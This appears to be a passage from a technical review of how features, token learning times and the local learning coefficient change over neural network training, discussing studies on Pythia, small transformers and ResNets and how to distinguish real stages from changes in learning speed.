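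Xu and colleagues find that features mostly form gradually. They worked mainly with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and repeated the analysis on other models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most strongly at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they measured how similar these tokens' representations were to each other, compared with those of randomly chosen tokens. Tokens for features that respond to one word were similar from the start. For features that respond to a broader concept, similarity started low, rose smoothly and levelled off.

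This measure averages over 300 pairs of tokens, so it can hide abrupt changes, as an average loss can. Xu and colleagues choose the tokens at the end of training, so the measure misses features that formed and later disappeared.

They divide training into a warm-up phase, an emergent phase and a convergent phase, but a curve that rises and levels off would fit this description even if its growth never changed in kind. They also found that many features kept changing direction after their meaning had settled, so a boundary based on meaning would come earlier than one based on direction. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025), which also uses sparse autoencoders, instead reports clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features emerge. The choice between autoencoders and crosscoders therefore does not fully explain the disagreement over abruptness.

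### Features that matter for a task

A model may have many features that it hardly uses. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore looked for features that affect subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct word would change if they set a feature to zero. They divided the size of this effect by its total over the checkpoints to get each checkpoint's share. One feature that detects prepositions had shares of 0, 0.01 and 0.99 over three checkpoints, so nearly all of its estimated effect was at the last one.

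Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, Pythia's accuracy on these tasks rose from close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, to above 90%. Accuracy then stayed about the same, although the model's features evidently changed a great deal. Some of the features with the largest effects mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens, and others mainly at the end of training. Early features often responded to fragments of words, whereas later ones responded to grammatical classes.

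These comparisons cannot show whether the change was abrupt. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints because accuracy or activations had shifted between them, and two or three such checkpoints would look distinct even if the change were gradual. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.

Learning can also reduce the number of features. In the multilingual BLOOM model, early checkpoints often had separate features for different languages, and features shared between languages later replaced them. If one shared feature replaces three, the count falls by two, even though the new feature is more general.

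Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measure the complexity of each feature instead of counting features. They extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Their measure is

K = 1 − (1/n)·Σ I_l

where n is the number of layers and I_l is the information about the feature that a linear probe can extract from layer l. If I_l is scaled so that a perfect readout scores 1, a colour that is readable in all of ten layers has K = 0, and a shape that is readable only in the last has K = 0.9.

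Simple features dominated early in training, and more complex ones emerged gradually. Meanwhile, the features that mattered most for the network's decisions became readable at earlier layers, which lowers their complexity, K. Average complexity could therefore rise or fall, depending on whether the new complex features or the simplification of important ones had the larger effect.

### The number of features and the size of the dictionary

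In their main analyses, Ge et al., Xu et al., and Bayazit et al. do not fit a power law to the number of features over training time. However, the figures Ge et al. report place a rough limit on growth in the number of features in Pythia-160M. Ge et al. count a feature as present at a checkpoint if its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. Most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, which means at least 20, and only 20 checkpoints come from step 2,000 or later. Since these features start to form around step 1,000, more than half of them must have been present by about step 2,000.

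From then until step 143,000, the number of emergent features could at most double. Doubling over this 70-fold increase in training time corresponds to an average growth exponent of only about 0.16. (This calculation is not from the paper.) So the count would jump around step 1,000 and then grow slowly, which does not look like a single power law.

However, the dictionary's size may have caused the slow growth, because the count can never exceed the number of entries. Suppose the true number of features grows as the square root of training time, from 10,000 at step 1,000 to about 31,600 at step 10,000 and 100,000 at step 100,000. If a dictionary with 32,768 entries recorded features in the order they appeared, the count at step 100,000 would be only 32,768. The measured growth exponent would fall from 0.5 between the first two counts to 0.02 between the last two, although the true exponent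 stayed at 0.5.

The limit could take effect before the dictionary is full. The crosscoder has to divide its entries among all the checkpoints, and 20 of the 32 checkpoints Ge and colleagues used come from the first 10,000 steps. Features that exist only late in training help reconstruct activations at few checkpoints, so the crosscoder is less likely to include them. Some entries may also never become active. Bayazit and colleagues, who used 16,384 entries, found more of these dead features when the checkpoints were further apart in training.

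Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders with dictionaries of between 6,144 and 98,304 entries on Pythia-160M. Larger dictionaries gave more accurate reconstructions, so the smaller ones must have left something out. Comparing growth exponents across these sizes would show how much the limit on dictionary size matters, just as repeating a measurement with more samples tests whether a bend in the participation ratio comes from having too few samples.

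But a larger dictionary may also split the same content into more entries. The largest one had an entry for plural nouns and another that specialised in plural nouns used as subjects, which a smaller dictionary might have combined. If the feature count keeps rising with dictionary size, only the shape of its growth during training could be meaningful, and only if that shape is the same for every dictionary.

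### The learning time of a token

Counting learned tokens does not require a dictionary. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* is based on more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. Most runs vary the amount of data or the model size, and the largest models were not trained the longest.

| What varies | Runs | Parameters | Training tokens |
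|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | 1 main run, 2 more for comparison | 1.5 billion | 300 billion in the main run |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

For the main run, the researchers recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints. A token here means one particular occurrence in its context, so the same word in two sentences counts twice. They approximated the loss on token i at step t by an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

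loss_i(t) ≈ end_i + Δ_i·[1 − σ(λ_i·(t − τ_i))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss falls by Δ_i in total and approaches end_i. The token's learning time, τ_i, is the step at which half of this fall has happened, and λ_i determines how sharp the fall is. The loss takes about 4.4/λ_i steps to go from 10% to 90% of its total fall. For a token whose loss falls from 5 to 1 with τ = 20,000 and λ = 0.002, this takes about 2,200 steps.

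The rate at which this loss falls is near zero at first, peaks at τ_i, and returns to zero. The paper calls this hump the token's learning pulse. When the researchers sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and moved the pulses to a common centre, the groups' average pulses had nearly the same shape. The learning times had a heavy-tailed distribution, roughly a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later.

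If g is the average pulse and p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, then the average loss L should fall at the rate

−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(t − τ) dτ

This operation, a *convolution*, places a copy of the average pulse at every token's learning time and adds up the copies. If twice as many tokens have learning times near step 10,000 as near step 20,000, the loss should fall about twice as fast at the earlier step.

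The calculated rate closely matched the measured one in the main run, and it still did when the researchers replaced the training step with the amount of data or the size of the model. They ran four further tests on small models of 19 million parameters, varying the data and how the models split text into tokens. In these tests, the formula accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate.

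The learning times also follow a plausible order. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages early, and code last. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short context before those that needed a long one. The average pulses for seven types of text had almost identical shapes (cosine similarities of at least 0.999), so the types differed mainly in timing.

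### Learned tokens are not learned skills

The number of tokens still to be learned can fall as a power law. For instance, if the distribution of learning times p(τ) is proportional to τ^(−1.5) and its tail has no upper limit, the number of remaining tokens falls as t^(−0.5). The number of learned tokens cannot keep growing as a power law, because with a fixed validation set it must level off as it approaches the total.

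The number of learned tokens also grows differently from the number of learned skills. In the parity model with a = 1, a network that has learned 100 skills can answer about 99.4% of examples, compared with 94% for one that has learned 10, because the added skills are rarely needed. To infer the number of skills from token learning times, one would need to know which tokens depend on the same skill.

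*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* offers a simple argument for how the number of underlying patterns might grow. Patterns in language build on each other in levels. Suppose each level has b times as many patterns as the one below and takes s times as long to learn. By the time a model reaches level l, the number of learned patterns has grown in proportion to b^l and the training time in proportion to s^l, so

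number of learned patterns ∝ t^(ln b / ln s)

If each successive level has twice as many patterns and four times the learning time, the exponent is 0.5. The paper also assumes that the model learns a token when it learns the last pattern the token depends on. This would explain a heavy-tailed distribution, but the paper assumes values of b and s for language without measuring them.

### Changing the data to change the learning times

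The researchers also tested whether learning times are useful for choosing training data. They trained a model with 290 million parameters and estimated the learning times of a billion randomly chosen tokens. They ranked the text samples by the fraction of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and divided the samples into ten groups. They then resumed training from the checkpoint at step 2,000, with more samples from the highest-ranked groups and fewer from the lowest. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

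In a second version, they extrapolated each sample's loss and favoured the samples they expected to improve most at the current stage of training. A model trained from scratch on 5 billion tokens reached the same losses about 1.12 times as fast, counting from step 1,000, when the new sampling began.

These gains show that learning times help predict which text is useful at each point in training. They are only weak evidence about whether learning is stepwise, because text on which the loss is about to fall would be useful even if the loss fell gradually.

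In a synthetic experiment, a small transformer learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, and the longer ones were harder. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell roughly in a straight line instead of following a power law, even though the loss on single examples still fell in steps. This supports the claim that the distribution of learning times determines the shape of the average loss curve.

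The researchers then resumed training from three checkpoints and shifted 10 percentage points of the sampling towards examples that the model was about to learn. The model reached a given loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The fitted learning times moved earlier, but the height of the pulses did not change consistently.

The order of learning was also fairly stable. The researchers compared the order in which two models, trained on different mixtures of easy and hard expressions, learned the same 5,955 examples. The two orders had a correlation of 0.87, although they differed more for examples learned late. On this task, changing the data mostly changed how fast the model learned, while the order stayed similar.

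### From steps in single tokens to stages of a network

A sigmoid can fit a token's loss well even if the loss doesn't fall in a step. The sigmoid's middle section is almost straight and its tail is almost exponential, so with freely adjustable plateaus it can closely match a steady decline. The fit also assigns every token exactly one learning time, so it misrepresents tokens that the model learns in two steps, or learns and later forgets. The researchers use the sigmoid as a convenient summary and do not claim that the loss follows it exactly.

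The recorded losses themselves are better evidence for steps. In the examples shown from three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token fell at similar times, so random fluctuation is an unlikely explanation. However, these examples were selected, like the fifty curves mentioned earlier.

The close match between the calculated and measured rates is expected if the individual fits are good, because both rates come from the same loss records and the average of good fits must be close to the average loss. Replacing each token's pulse with a common one could have failed even with good fits. It works if the size and sharpness of the drop in a token's loss do not depend strongly on when the token is learned.

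A common pulse also means that learning a token takes about the same number of steps early and late in training. In the parity model, a skill learned ten times later takes ten times as long to learn. The arithmetic experiment agrees with the common pulse, since the fitted sharpness did not depend strongly on learning time. On a logarithmic axis, late learning would look much more abrupt than early learning at the same pace. A fall that takes 2,200 steps spans 11% of the time elapsed if it is centred on step 20,000, but only about 1% if it is centred on step 200,000.

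The loss on a token can also fall without any change in its representation. The last step of a language model compares the representation with a stored vector for each possible token. *Learning to Read Out* describes how training moves the correct token's stored vector towards the representation and the other vectors away from it. The loss alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the representation or the stored vectors changed. A combined study would have to measure features and token losses at the same checkpoints and test whether a feature appears before the loss drops on the tokens that depend on it.

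Sharp steps in the learning of single tokens would divide the whole network's training into stages only if many tokens or features changed at about the same time. The distribution of token learning times has a long, smooth tail with no evident boundary, but the loss follows a power law only after an initial period of adjustment. Ge and colleagues found their burst of new features at a similarly early point, around step 1,000 in Pythia. Both kinds of count are therefore compatible with one early change followed by long, gradual accumulation.

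## Complexity read from the loss landscape

The *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, measures how precisely one must set a network's weights to keep its loss low. Unlike counts of features and tokens, it doesn't depend on what a researcher decides to count. It comes from singular learning theory, the statistics of models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Researchers have used it to divide training runs into stages.

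### How the volume of good weights shrinks

The *loss landscape* is the loss regarded as a surface over the space of all possible weights. Take weights w* at the bottom of a valley in this surface, and let the loss exceed its minimum by a small tolerance ε. The nearby weights that stay within the tolerance fill a volume V(ε), which shrinks as ε does. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the power λ in the law that this volume follows for very small ε:

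V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant. In some landscapes the law has an extra logarithmic factor, which does not affect λ.

For a network with one weight w, the volume is a length. If the loss is w², it is within the tolerance ε for every w from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the interval from 0.2 to 0.02 when the loss is w², but only from 0.63 to 0.2 when it is w⁴. A valley that is flatter than quadratic in some direction is *degenerate*, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy.

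The LLC does not measure how steep a valley is. With a loss of 100w² instead of w², the interval is ten times shorter at every tolerance, but it shrinks at the same rate as the tolerance falls, so the LLC is still 1/2.

When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions to the LLC add up. A loss of w_1² + w_2⁴ + w_3⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a fourth weight with no effect on the loss would add nothing. If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, the LLC is d/2, so one can think of it as half the number of weights that matter. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), where λ is the LLC, so specifying the weights to the new tolerance takes λ more bits. Unlike estimates of the weights' algorithmic complexity, the LLC ignores any detail of the weights that does not affect the loss.

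### An indirect link to representations

The LLC depends on a network's activations only through the loss, so the representations can change while the LLC stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the neuron had little variance, this rescaling can raise the layer's effective rank, as in the earlier example of a layer with two inputs. It doesn't change the LLC, which Lau and colleagues prove is invariant to any smooth, invertible change of coordinates in weight space.

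The LLC also depends on the network's architecture, not just on the function it computes, as Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. An algorithm written as a formula has no LLC until a particular network implements it.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Exact values are known for only a few kinds of network. For the others, Lau and colleagues perturb the weights at random and measure how much the loss rises. If ℓ_n is the average loss on n examples, the estimate is

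estimated LLC = nβ · [average of ℓ_n(w) − ℓ_n(w*)]

The average runs over weights w drawn with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·ℓ_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

A larger β concentrates the samples on weights with a low loss, and a larger γ keeps them closer to w*. Without the γ term, the formula gives the right answer for both one-weight networks. When the loss is w², its average is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. When the loss is w⁴, its average is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

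Researchers draw the samples with *stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics*. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to checkpoints of two small transformers.

| Setting | Language model | Regression model |
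|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | About 3 million | About 50,000 |
| Sampling runs per checkpoint | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per sampling run | 200 | 5,000 (first 1,000 discarded) |
| Examples per batch | 100 | 1,024 |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

Lau and colleagues' LLC estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true value is known from theory. The true value is unknown for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, so they only compare runs with one another. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next) all went with a lower LLC and better test accuracy. Most of the runs reached a training loss of about zero, so this difference would not have shown up in the loss. The learning rate therefore seems to affect which solution a network finds, as well as how fast it gets there.

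The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. The sampler might therefore move to weights with a lower average loss than the checkpoint, which would make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues reply that their estimates were stable throughout training as long as γ was large enough, though they acknowledge that no theory explains why. They suggest that the estimate may describe a different landscape, in which the checkpoint is at a critical point.

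Holding the samples close to the checkpoint has a cost, however. For one weight with a loss of a·w², including the γ term changes the result from 1/2 to

nβ·a / (2nβ·a + γ)

For the language model, nβ was about 21.7. The paper's text gives γ as 100, but its table of settings lists 200. With γ = 100, the formula gives 0.49 for a = 100 and 0.15 for a = 1 (original calculation). The estimate can therefore change when a valley becomes steeper or shallower, even though the true LLC does not. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found that two standard measures of curvature moved in the opposite direction to their LLC estimates for parts of the run, so curvature cannot explain all of the changes in the estimates. But those measures mainly reflect the steepest directions, while γ mostly distorts the contribution of the shallow ones.

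The sampler needs careful tuning. The estimate can diverge if the sampler's steps are too large, and does not settle if they are too small. Settings that work on the final checkpoint can fail on earlier ones, so Hoogland and colleagues tuned them at the end of training and checked them on some earlier checkpoints. Changing the batch size made little difference.

### Stages in two small transformers

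The language model of Hoogland and colleagues had two layers of *attention heads*, components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. It learned to predict text from the Pile, a large public text collection. The regression model received sequences of inputs and noisy outputs, and learned to predict the output for each new input. A different random linear function generated each sequence. To predict well, the model had to infer the function from the examples in the sequence, an ability called *in-context learning*.

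Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and marked a stage boundary at each plateau, where the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step is zero or dips close to zero. They then looked for changes in what the models did and how they worked.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
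| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the preceding token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | None found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last layers go to zero |
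| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same decline continues and spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | After 320,000 | None found |

The language model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs around the end of LM1. Deleting information about token positions made almost no difference up to that point, but did more and more damage afterwards. This fits the account of LM2, because a model needs information about the order of tokens to recognise longer sequences.

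*Induction heads* continue a repeated pattern. If token A is followed by token B and A appears again later, an induction head attends back to the first A, which helps the model predict B. The induction head relies on another head, in the layer below, that attends to the preceding token. Hoogland and colleagues tested for both kinds of head on sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language could not help. They also measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference grew as the induction heads formed, so the model had begun to learn from context.

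With enough measurements, a researcher could probably find some change in any interval. The induction heads are unlikely to be a chance finding, because earlier work had already described them and linked them to in-context learning. They developed over more than one stage. The heads involved began writing to and reading from the same directions during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions, and attention to the preceding token strengthened through both LM3 and LM4.

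In the regression model, the best prediction without examples is zero, because the random functions average to zero. The mean squared prediction dropped to 0.1, less than the variance of the noise in the outputs (0.125), just after the end of LR1. In LR2, the model then learned to use the examples.

The LLC fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4, so the models became simpler while they were still learning. Hoogland and colleagues partly explain the fall in the regression model. A large fraction of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, leaving only a few activations to determine the prediction. Many other weights then had little effect on the loss, which would lower the LLC. The model's representations had started to simplify earlier, as the vectors that encode the inputs and their positions began to lose dimensions near the end of LR2, when the LLC was still rising. For the fall in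 LM3, Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that interaction between heads may play a part.

### How firm the boundaries are

Hoogland and colleagues list the choices that affect where the boundaries between stages fall: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to take the slope against the training step or its logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must come. Once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and the first four stages of the language model and all five of the regression model appeared in every run. In three of the five language model runs, the last stage split into further stages.

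Peaks and troughs are more reliable boundaries than pauses. Stretching the time axis cannot remove a peak, but a temporary slowdown in learning can create a pause in a curve that keeps moving in the same direction. The boundary between LR3 and LR4 is a pause of this kind, since the LLC falls on both sides and the same weights keep shrinking. At step 40,000, however, the LLC turns from rising to falling, the loss visibly changes, and the model starts to lose accuracy on large inputs. In the language model, the loss does not change as clearly at the boundaries.

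The experiments establish only that the LLC and the models changed at similar times, despite the word "drives" in the title. Hoogland and colleagues leave cause to future work and describe the two models as case studies. The language model was tiny, with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and none of the fully connected layers found in ordinary transformers. Its early learning resembles that of Pythia. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia's predictions also approached the frequencies of token pairs before most features formed. But this doesn't show that the LLC of a model as large as Pythia would have the same plateaus.

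### Complexity of a single attention head

An LLC for the whole network can hide differences in how its components develop. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses *refined LLCs*, which are estimated by sampling only one attention head's weights and holding all the others fixed. A refined LLC can also use another kind of text in place of the training data, to measure how precisely the head's weights are tuned to that text.

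In the same kind of two-layer language model, the method gave similar curves for all the heads at first, but the curves later separated. Grouping the heads automatically by the shape of their curves recovered the types that Wang and colleagues had identified from the heads' behaviour, such as induction heads. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, ended with low values, whereas heads that had memorised many common token combinations ended with high ones.

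The two induction heads had nearly the same refined LLC on the training data but different values on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that the head with the higher value on code had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled that head, many of the model's predictions that worsened most involved punctuation and special characters, as they expected. This is a stronger test than drawing a boundary and then finding a change, because they based their hypothesis on the refined LLC and checked it with a different method.

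The complexity of different components can also move in opposite directions within a stage. Wang and colleagues estimated the complexity of the attention heads using text with only simple patterns, generated by a one-layer model. During stage LM3, the estimates began to fall for memorising heads in the first layer while rising for heads in the second. The researchers trust the order of such estimates more than their size, because the true values are unknown.

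### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Singular learning theory also predicts when a more complex solution should replace a simpler one, though for Bayesian inference rather than for ordinary training. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest *free energy*, which is approximately

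F = n·ℓ + λ·ln n

where ℓ is the solution's loss and λ its LLC. Suppose one solution has a loss that is higher by 0.02 and an LLC that is lower by 100. At 10,000 examples, its extra loss costs 200 but its simplicity saves about 921, so inference prefers it. At 100,000 examples, the cost is 2,000 and the saving about 1,151, so the more accurate solution wins. The preference switches at about 54,500 examples.

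Carroll and colleagues use this trade-off to explain a detour in the training of regression transformers with 2.65 million weights. They generated each training sequence from one of M fixed linear functions instead of using a new function each time. A network can then use a general method that works for any linear function, or memorise the M functions and identify which one fits the examples. Memorising is more accurate on the training functions but fails on new ones.

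With few functions, networks went straight to memorising. With between 16 and 128, they first approached the general method and then moved away from it, so their loss on new functions fell and then rose. With 362 or more, they reached the general method and stayed there. In the finished networks, the LLC of the memorising solution increased with M and overtook that of the general one at around the point where the detours began, as the explanation requires. Above 32 functions, however, the LLC of the memorising solution unexpectedly levelled off, which fits the explanation less well. The formula also implies that networks should always end up at the more accurate solution, but those with 362 or more functions stayed at the general method. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have lacked capacity or training time.

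A 2023 experiment by Zhongtian Chen and others, summarised by Lau and colleagues, shows stepwise growth more clearly in a toy model of superposition built from small autoencoders. The loss fell in steps as the LLC rose in steps. These steps corresponded to rapid changes in how the network arranged its features, so they marked changes in the kind of representation as well as in the speed of learning. The same transitions occurred in Bayesian inference and in ordinary training, which gives some support for applying the Bayesian theory to ordinary training. The theory explains stages of falling complexity less well. A lower LLC reduces the free energy if the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full account of these stages an open problem.

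### A transition that starts a power law

The LLC can also level off just as another quantity begins to follow a power law. In *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer-like network to predict how particles move as they fall under gravity and collide. Its attention heads pass information between particles instead of between words. Over five training runs, some heads learned to detect collisions, directing about 95% of their attention to particles very close by.

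For each head, the researchers measured the correlation between the distance separating two particles and the attention from one to the other. In most of the heads that learned to detect collisions, this correlation began to follow a power law in the training step at the same time as collision detection appeared and the head's refined LLC reached a plateau. Of the six exceptions, three had a power law with a positive exponent and three had no clear power law. No head without collision detection showed a power law.

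One head learned to detect collisions in two steps. It first detected them only near the bottom of the container, while its correlation followed one power law and its LLC levelled off briefly. When it began to detect them almost everywhere, the exponent changed sharply and the LLC rose to a higher plateau, so the new power law and the new stage were part of the same event.

Slow movement near a degenerate critical point could produce this pattern. Let x be the distance of a single weight from the bottom of a valley, and suppose training moves it downhill at a speed equal to the slope. In a quadratic valley with height r·x²/2, the slope is r·x, so the weight covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance in each unit of time, and x shrinks exponentially. In a quartic valley with height x⁴/4, the slope is only x³, which becomes tiny near the bottom. The equation dx/dt = −x³ means that 1/x²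 grows at a constant rate of 2. Starting from x = 1, this gives

x(t) = 1/√(1 + 2t)

which approaches a power law with exponent −1/2.

| Time | Distance in a quadratic valley (r = 0.01) | Distance in a quartic valley |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^(−44) | 0.0071 |

A theorem by Stanisław Łojasiewicz extends this reasoning to many weights. If the slope near a minimum is at least proportional to the square root of the height above it, the distance to the minimum shrinks exponentially. If the slope is only at least proportional to the height raised to a power θ between 1/2 and 1, the distance shrinks at least as fast as t to the power −(1 − θ)/(2θ − 1). For the quartic valley, θ is 3/4, so the exponent is again −1/2.

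The LLC alone does not determine the exponent. The losses w_1⁴ + w_2⁴ and w² both have an LLC of 1/2, but training approaches the minimum by a power law for the first and exponentially for the second. Hitchcock and colleagues note that the general relationship is complicated and not fully understood.

They hypothesize that when a head starts to detect collisions, it enters a degenerate valley and then approaches the bottom slowly. They did not observe the valley itself, and all the evidence comes from one network design. The theory also describes the distance from the final value, but they plotted the correlation itself, which would follow the same law only if it approached zero.

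A fitted exponent also depends on the step from which time is counted. Suppose a head enters a quartic valley at step 10,000 and the distance then shrinks as the −1/2 power of the number of steps since entry. The average log-log slope of the distance against total steps is about −1.9 between steps 11,000 and 20,000, but about −0.54 between steps 100,000 and 200,000. The fitted exponent can therefore change long after a transition while the head stays in the same valley.

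If the hypothesis is right, structures that form early will be more precise at the end of training than those that form late. In a run of 100,000 steps, a head that entered such a valley at step 1,000 would end about a third as far from the bottom as one that entered at step 90,000. If the approach were exponential, both could be almost at the bottom by then.

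## How to tell a stage from a change of speed

A network doesn't necessarily learn at a constant rate per training step, so a complexity curve reflects both the sequence of representations the network passes through and how fast it passes through them. To separate the two, a researcher needs either a comparison that doesn't depend on training time or an experiment that changes the sequence or the speed but not both.

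### Re-timing a run

Suppose a proxy is 10 at step 1,000, 12 at step 5,000, 50 at step 6,000 and 52 at step 10,000. Plotted against the training step, it has two plateaus with a jump between them. If we label each checkpoint with its proxy value instead of its step, the labels still increase from one checkpoint to the next, so we have only stretched some parts of the time axis and squeezed others. But the curve is now a straight line, because it plots the proxy against itself.

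The same relabelling straightens any continuous curve that only rises. A network would give exactly these readings if it followed one course throughout, moving slowly at first, quickly between steps 5,000 and 6,000, and then slowly again. Even a sharp bend in a single rising curve therefore cannot prove that training entered a new stage.

Re-timing keeps the checkpoints in order, so it cannot remove a reversal or change the order in which a network learns things. If one network learns skill A before skill B and another learns B before A, re-timing cannot make the two runs match.

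A reversal is thus stronger evidence of a stage than a bend, but it may still result from how the proxy is calculated. Suppose two directions both start with variance 1. The first grows to 10, and later the second does too. The effective rank falls from 2 to 1.36 and then returns to 2, although neither variance ever falls. A reversal is therefore a reason to look for a stage, but establishing one requires evidence of what the network learns before and after the reversal.

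### Comparing paths without the clock

On a plot of one proxy against another, a change of speed alters the spacing of the checkpoints but leaves them on the same path. For example, suppose one run has a probe error of 0.5 when its effective rank reaches 40, and a second run takes twice as many steps to reach that rank. If the second run's probe error is also 0.5 at that point, the two runs may differ only in speed. If it is 0.7, speed alone cannot explain the difference.

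A turn in the path of a single run is harder to interpret. The points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on a curve, but taking the square root of the second number puts them on a straight line. If both proxies only rise, a similar rescaling of one can remove the turn. The turn that Janik and Witaszczyk found in ResNet-56 may therefore depend on the scales of their two measures. If one proxy reverses while the other keeps rising, no such rescaling can straighten the path.

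Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared training runs at equal progress instead of equal steps, because two runs that differ only in speed look different at the same step. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations and recorded each network's predictions at about 70 points in training. They then gave each checkpoint a progress score between 0 and 1, which marks the nearest point on the shortest path from complete ignorance, where every class has the same probability, to the correct labels.

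Larger networks followed a similar path to smaller ones of similar design but moved further along it with each update, as one would expect from a change of speed. The optimisation method had little effect on the path, but networks with different architectures followed distinguishable paths. The comparison covers the networks' predictions, which can stay the same while their representations change. It also tests only whether runs follow the same path, and a shared path could still have stages.

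### How the time axis changes the picture

On a logarithmic axis, a transition from step 1,000 to step 3,000 covers log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 of a *decade* (a factor of ten). A transition of the same length from step 99,000 to step 101,000 covers about 0.009 of a decade.

On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, the length of a Pythia run, the early transition takes up about 9% of the width and looks gradual, while the late one takes up less than 0.2% and looks like a vertical jump. On a linear axis, each takes up 1.4%. Neither axis is right for every process. In the parity model, learning each skill takes up the same width on a logarithmic axis, whereas drops in the loss on single tokens all take up about the same width on a linear one.

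A logarithmic axis can also influence where researchers draw boundaries between stages. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They describe an initial learning phase from step 1,000 to 10,000 and a critical phase from step 10,000 to 100,000. Each phase covers a tenfold increase in steps, so the two look equally long on a logarithmic axis, although the second lasts ten times as long. Accuracy, the linguistic information in the representations and the agreement between seeds do change over these periods, but such round boundaries are more likely to come from the axis than from the networks.

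### Testing a power law

Three different laws can agree at both ends of a fitted range. In an invented example, a power law, a logarithmic curve and a saturating curve all pass through 20 at step 100 and 80 at step 10,000. With each tenfold increase in steps, the power law doubles, the logarithmic curve gains 30, and the saturating curve halves its distance to a ceiling of 100.

| Step | Power law | Logarithmic | Saturating |
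|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 160 | 110 | 90 |

Within the fitted range, the curves differ most around step 1,000, but they differ far more one decade later. A researcher can therefore fit each law to the earlier part of a run and test it on steps from the end. Checkpoints picked at random from the middle make a poor test, because each lies between two neighbours used in the fit and almost any smooth curve predicts it well.

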